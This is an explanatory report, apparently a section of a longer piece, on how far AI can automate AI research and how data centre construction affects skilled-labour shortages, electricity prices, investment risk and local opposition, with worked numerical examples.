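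AI has done less well when it has to find a new method without help. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best result achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. This early version of the test used a single technique, so the score could be quite different for another. The result still suggests that agents can be very useful to researchers while being far from able to replace them.

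Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

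In November 2026, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, had described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both accounts could be true. If research is getting harder, AI might be providing a lot of help just to keep progress steady. AI's contribution may also have grown since the company collected its data. But the October report was based on measurements, and Kavukcuoglu made his claim in an interview. If those measurements are right and extra compute helped put Argon above the trend, slower construction would probably have meant a weaker model.

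## What do delays and rising prices do to the loop?

Even if the loop eventually frees more workers than it uses, it can make workers scarcer at first, because building a data centre uses labour years before the data centre saves any. Faster expansion makes this early shortage worse.

### Three years before the first saving

Suppose a region has 2,000 workers and can't recruit more. A unit of automated capacity takes two worker-years to build, all in the year construction starts. Three years later it begins to save one worker-year annually. For simplicity, units never wear out and anyone can do any job. The table shows how many worker-years of work the region gets done outside the project, including the work that finished units do.

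| Year | 100 new units a year | 400 new units a year | 100 new units, then 50% more each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 1,550 |
| 4 | 1,900 | 1,600 | 1,425 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,238 |
| 6 | 2,100 | 2,400 | 956 |
| 7 | 2,200 | 2,800 | Not enough workers |

At a steady pace, the shortage lasts four years. Building four times as fast makes both the shortage and the later gains four times as large. Either way, it takes the region until the ninth year to make up for all the work it gave up, even though each unit, within two years of starting up, does as much work as it took to build.

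In the last column, the region does less than half its usual amount of other work by year 6, and in year 7 the plan would need 2,278 builders. But if the region kept building at the year 6 rate, it would be doing more than its usual amount of other work by year 9. The loop works in all three cases, but in the third, constantly speeding up construction keeps postponing the benefit.

In the earlier labour model, an industry that grew too fast used more labour than it freed. A longer delay lowers the growth rate at which this happens, even if each unit takes the same amount of labour to build. With these numbers, the limit is about 30% a year when units begin saving labour three years after construction starts, but it would be 50% if they began after one year.

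### Pay and building costs near data centres

Pay for skilled trades has risen quickly where companies are building the most data centres. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an analysis by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG of the 12 states with the most data centre construction. Weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists in those states rose by nearly 7% a year between early 2024 and early 2026, compared with about 4% across all industries nationwide. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data centres, because pay for these trades may also have risen quickly in other states.

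A comparison within one trade is more convincing. In the first quarter of 2026, pay was 6.7% higher than a year earlier at electrical contractors that work on non-residential buildings, and 2.6% higher at those that wire homes. KPMG found that this was the widest gap since at least 2000. Factories and offices are also non-residential, but they probably don't explain the gap. KPMG's *Construction spending sinks overall* (2026) reports that spending on factory construction in July was 22% lower than a year earlier, while spending on data centres was 57% higher. Without data centres and the power projects that supply them, non-residential construction would have shrunk.

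Building costs rose by more than 7% in a year in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas, compared with 3.9% nationally, according to Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026). Much of the national increase has other causes. KPMG reports that diesel cost 44% more in July than a year earlier and that tariffs were keeping metal prices high. But expensive diesel and metals raise costs everywhere, so they can't easily explain why costs rose faster in those three cities.

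There is little sign that data centres are causing a nationwide shortage of builders. Total US construction spending fell by 3.8% in the year to July. On KPMG's figures, data centre spending rose by about $27 billion a year while all other construction fell by about $110 billion. Electricians can still be scarce in Dallas during a national slump, because carpenters laid off in other states can't do electricians' work.

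Local competition for workers can also slow the loop directly. Oxford Economics says data centre developers compete for electricians and construction managers with companies building power plants and transmission lines. A developer who outbids a power company for a crew may finish the building sooner but then wait longer for electricity. Data centre operators also hire workers away from each other. Mark Kidd of Iron Mountain, which runs data centres, called this unsustainable in Fierce Network's *Data center labor poaching drives up customer costs*.

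Studies of whole counties find smaller effects on pay, or none. In an analysis published by Fortune (2026), local wages rose by about 1.1% in the first three years after a county's first data centre opened. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* compares places that got a large data centre with places where a developer announced one and then cancelled it. Wages didn't change, but home prices rose by 2% to 5%. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found increases in both wages and house prices, with the strongest effects on construction in the early years.

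These results are compatible with a severe shortage of electricians. A county's average pay includes teachers and shop workers, so a large pay rise for a few hundred electricians barely affects it. The Fortune and Brookings studies start measuring when a data centre opens, after most of the builders have left. The Brookings data end in 2024, before the largest AI sites opened.

### Homebuilders lose their electricians

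Near OpenAI's site in Abilene, the builder Gene Lantrip told The Texas Tribune that houses now take two months longer to finish than before the data centres came. His electrical contractor had lost two lead workers and several helpers to the site. Another local contractor, Scotty Wristen, pays $20 an hour and lost five workers to data centres that pay $35 plus overtime and a daily allowance. Wristen now trains teenagers straight from high school as replacements, and their mistakes delay work and cost money for the first four or five months.

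Two months is one builder's estimate, not an average for Texas. The National League of Cities' *Building the Skilled Labor Workforce to Facilitate Housing Production* (2026) cites a similar national figure from the Home Builders Institute, which found that a lack of workers added about two months to the time needed to build a house. That figure covers labour shortages of every kind, including those caused by retirements. But Lantrip's comparison with the period just before the data centres arrived does suggest a local effect, since a data centre a few miles away was hiring the people who had wired Lantrip's houses.

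Osmonbekov reports that, nationally, contractors that work on homes lost 27,800 jobs in the year to November, while those that work on other buildings added 80,600. Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors, doubts that data centres alone explain the slump in homebuilding and attributes it mostly to high mortgage rates and house prices.

But homebuilders report more trouble finding workers, even though a fall in demand for houses should make electricians easier to hire. Averaged across nine trades, 47% of builders said in September that they were short of workers, up from 42% in April 2025. That was higher than at any time in the housing boom of 2004 to 2006, when they were starting over 1.8 million homes a year, compared with 1.36 million last year. Data centres probably drew away some of the missing workers, while others retired or stayed away because of the immigration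 crackdown, but the survey can't separate these causes.

A shortage of construction workers can also raise house prices without raising pay. KPMG studied counties where immigration enforcement reduced the construction workforce between 2008 and 2013. Builders there put up fewer homes, and prices of comparable new homes rose by 12% to 17% within three years, but construction wages didn't rise. Studies that measure only wages could therefore miss much of the cost.

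### Do data centres raise electricity bills?

Until recently, data centres may have lowered household electricity rates. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that the growth of data centres between 2019 and 2024 made the average American household's rate about 6% lower than it would otherwise have been. They helped pay for power lines and other fixed costs, so each customer paid a smaller share.

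Data centres can lower the price households pay for electricity even when they raise the wholesale price, which is what generators charge for power. Suppose a household pays 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, half for power and half for fixed costs. New data centres increase sales by 10% and the wholesale price by 5%. Power now costs 8.4 cents, but the fixed costs are spread over more sales and fall to 7.3 cents per unit, so the household pays 15.7 cents. If the grid has no spare capacity, and the network has to grow by 10% to carry the extra power, fixed costs stay at 8 cents per unit. If the wholesale price also rises by 20%, the household pays 17.6 cents.

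The 6% estimate is uncertain. Cheap power attracts data centres, so Watten and colleagues needed something that influenced where companies built them but had no other effect on electricity rates. They used the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947, which predicts data centre growth only weakly. They also warn that supply constraints could reverse the effect.

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) calculates that existing data centres have already raised wholesale electricity prices by 3% to 5% on average, and by much more near large clusters. By 2028 the increase could be 20% with moderate construction and 50% if developers build what they propose and use it heavily. *Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation* (Kay, Kilian and Taylor) estimates that data centres would add only 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to overall US inflation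 in 2030 under plausible assumptions.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced data-centre projects in Texas that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. Household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in summer, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. If power companies could build gas plants beside the data centres, the increase would fall to 0.92 cents.

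Many of those projects will never open, but the increase would not shrink in proportion. If only a quarter of the capacity opened, the wholesale part of the increase would still be 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents if all of it opened. Shortages also depend heavily on location. Without new infrastructure, adding five gigawatts of demand in Abilene would leave 5.6 terawatt-hours unserved over a summer, more than 100 times as much as the same demand would in Houston.

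Customers can also start paying before a data centre opens. The grid operator PJM holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity for future years. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that PJM's independent monitor attributed 40% of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centres expected to open in 2027 and 2028. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers and What to Do About Them* notes that similar growth has raised bills more in some regions than in others, and points to market rules like these as a reason. Such rules affect who pays and when, but they can't shorten the wait for a turbine.

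### Three models of data centre growth

System models combine such effects to show how they interact over time. None of the three considered here includes the workers who build data centres and power plants.

En-ROADS, a climate simulator from Climate Interactive, has three reinforcing loops and two balancing loops for data centres. In the reinforcing loops, people find new applications for AI as they use it more; experience makes computing cheaper, so people use more; and AI can make the whole economy more productive, which increases demand for computing. In the balancing loops, the costs of infrastructure and energy restrain growth, but this restraint weakens as experience lowers those costs.

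In the main scenario, data centres' electricity use rises from about 810 terawatt-hours in 2026 to nearly 6,500 in 2100. The starting figure is high compared with the IEA's 485 for 2025. The third reinforcing loop most closely resembles the one between AI and its infrastructure, but its strength is set to zero in this scenario because the effect is so uncertain, though users can turn it on. Climate Interactive expects AI to add to emissions before it benefits the climate, much as construction uses labour before automation saves it.

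The Norwegian risk-management company DNV built a more detailed model. Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, in *Feeding the Machine*, describe five reinforcing and four balancing loops that connect data centres, chip production and power grids. The share of planned data centres that companies can build is the smaller of two ratios:

share built = min(available power / power needed, available chips / chips needed)

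If there is enough power for 80% of the planned sites and enough chips for 90%, companies build 80%. A third ratio for electricians would be easy to add. If there were enough electricians for only 60% of the sites, companies would build 60%, and extra power would make no difference.

In DNV's results, data centres' energy demand in North America more than quadruples between 2025 and 2060. In the main run, the grid can add up to 15 gigawatts a year and never limits growth. When Özgün and colleagues cut the available grid capacity to a half or a quarter, the growth of AI data centres began to slow in the 2030s. That slowdown seems to start too late, since some developers already wait years for a grid connection.

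Crosier and colleagues focus on electricity prices in Texas. Data centres need 8 gigawatts at the start, and their demand grows by 6 gigawatts a year. Everyone else needs 55 gigawatts, which grows by 3% a year. If nobody built new power plants, the wholesale price would rise from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour in about ten years. If companies kept adding plants at roughly the recent rate, the price would average about $33 in 2031.

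When an investor chooses how much to build to maximise profit, the price in the model reaches $46 to $49 within six years. The investor holds back because new plants reduce the price that existing ones earn. Suppose the investor owns 63 gigawatts and sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour. If another gigawatt lowers the price to $39, hourly revenue falls from $2.52 million to about $2.50 million, before counting the cost of construction.

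This result depends heavily on having one investor who owns every power plant. A newcomer with no plants would gain $39,000 an hour from the same gigawatt, so it would have a strong incentive to build it. Real markets are in between, with large companies that own many plants and newcomers that own none. The calculation also gives plants no value after six years, which discourages investment towards the end of that period.

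Leaving out labour matters most where data centres and power plants compete for workers. In DNV's model, rising demand for power leads to investment in the grid, which later allows more data centres. In reality, the data centres under construction may employ the electricians who would have expanded the grid, so the investment takes longer to have an effect.

### Steady growth, a plateau or a slump

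Growth can stay steady if suppliers expand about as fast as orders grow. It levels off if rising costs discourage new projects early enough, for example when a developer sees what electricians charge in Dallas and decides not to build there. A boom is more likely to overshoot and end in a slump when companies keep ordering equipment long after they have ordered enough.

Long lead times make this mistake easy. Suppose a region is short of 10 gigawatts of generating capacity, and turbines take five years to arrive. If developers order 10 gigawatts every year until the first delivery, they will have ordered 50 gigawatts to fill a gap of 10. One company would keep track of its own orders, but rival companies may each try to fill the same gap. This problem doesn't arise in Binder's model of a fully automated economy because a single planner makes all the decisions.

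Orders can also overstate demand. In their inflation study, Kay and colleagues describe planned data centres as options, because companies apply in several places without intending to build at all of them. A utility that planned for every application would build far too much, but ignoring too many would leave real customers waiting.

The boom's effects on workers also depend on how long equipment lasts. Suppose a company has 10 gigawatts of data centres, with chips that last five years and buildings and power equipment that last twenty. If it adds 3 gigawatts a year, it orders chips for 5 gigawatts, because it also has to replace 2 gigawatts of old ones. It orders buildings and power equipment for 3.5 gigawatts, because only 0.5 gigawatts of those need replacing. If it stops expanding, chip orders fall by 60%, but orders for buildings and power equipment fall by 86%. Most of the electricians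 on its sites would lose that work even if every data centre stayed open.

Borrowed money would make such a slump worse. In the earlier example, a one-gigawatt site cost $44 billion, earned $15 billion a year after running costs, and needed $6.7 billion a year for replacements. If its owner had borrowed 80% of the cost at 8%, interest would be $2.8 billion a year. If earnings fell by 40%, an owner with no debt would still have $2.3 billion a year left after replacements, but the indebted owner would be $0.5 billion short before repaying any of the loan. The indebted owner might have to stop replacing chips or sell the site.

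More efficient computers could either prevent a power shortage or make it worse. Suppose computing becomes twice as efficient and its price halves. If people then do 60% more computing, electricity use falls by 20%, but if they do 150% more, it rises by 25%. Economists call the extra computing a rebound effect. When Özgün and colleagues halved the improvement in chip performance in DNV's model, energy demand fell drastically, apparently because people had less reason to use more computing.

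Both outcomes have happened before. Electricity use by data centres doubled worldwide between 2000 and 2005, but during the 2010s it stayed at around 1% to 2% of global supply, largely because efficiency improved. The spread of AI has since pushed it up again.

### Is the industry building too much?

Good evidence shows that demand is strong, but the evidence that it will last long enough to pay for everything under construction is weaker. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. It lists speculative data centre projects and some private AI companies among the riskier parts. High revenue and profit margins support the value of the largest suppliers. Nvidia, for example, earned $75.2 billion from data centres in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year.

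However, a supplier's revenue can look healthy until the end of a boom because it comes from customers' spending. Nvidia's sales show that companies are buying chips, but not that the chips will earn back their cost. Wang and Chen warn that investment has grown faster than customers' payments in some parts of the industry. They also see a risk from circular financing, in which companies that do business with each other also fund each other. For example, if a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips, the chipmaker's sales rise without any new money from AI users.

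Equipment makers have good reason to hesitate before building new factories. Suppose a turbine factory costs $1 billion, takes three years to build and earns $200 million a year while demand is high. If the boom lasts another ten years, the factory earns $1.4 billion. If it lasts only six, the factory earns $600 million, which is less than it cost to build. A longer construction time makes a loss more likely, because more of the boom passes before the first sale. Data centre companies could take on some of the risk by paying deposits or signing long contracts.

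Some evidence suggests this caution, but none of it is conclusive. PJM's auction in July 2026 attracted only about 525 megawatts of new capacity for 2028–29, although expected demand for that year had risen by about 2 gigawatts. Crosier and colleagues see this as a sign that high prices don't guarantee enough investment in time. Caution could explain the result, but so could turbine shortages and slow grid connections. The 22% fall in factory construction that KPMG reports suggests that American manufacturers as a group aren't rushing to expand, but the figure covers every kind of factory.

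Past forecasts also give suppliers reason to be careful. Özgün and colleagues recall that a 1999 *Forbes* article predicted the internet and personal computers would use nearly half of America's electricity within a decade. By the mid-2000s, computing used only a few per cent. A utility that had built power plants for the higher figure would have had plants it didn't need. It is also hard to know how many workers to train, since CSIS's high estimate of the extra skilled workers needed by 2030 is more than twice its low one.

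### Local opposition

Rising bills and house prices can also stop construction through politics. At least 75 projects worth about $130 billion were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research project Data Center Watch, cited by the University of Florida. Brookings counts more than 100 communities that have enacted moratoriums, and over 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year. At least 15 states have considered pausing construction, though Maine's governor vetoed a pause there and similar measures failed in New Hampshire and Wisconsin.

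The $130 billion probably overstates the effect on total compute. It includes delays as well as refusals, and a company that loses one site may build at another it had already applied for. But moving adds expense if the new site is farther from power lines or skilled workers. KPMG reports that three-quarters of voters don't want a data centre in their community, and expects the greatest risks to the boom from 2028 onwards.

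Technology companies can weaken this balancing loop by paying more of the costs themselves. In March 2026, seven of them signed a White House pledge to protect other customers from higher electricity bills. Paying for new power lines could reduce opposition over bills, but it wouldn't help Wristen replace the five workers it lost in Abilene.
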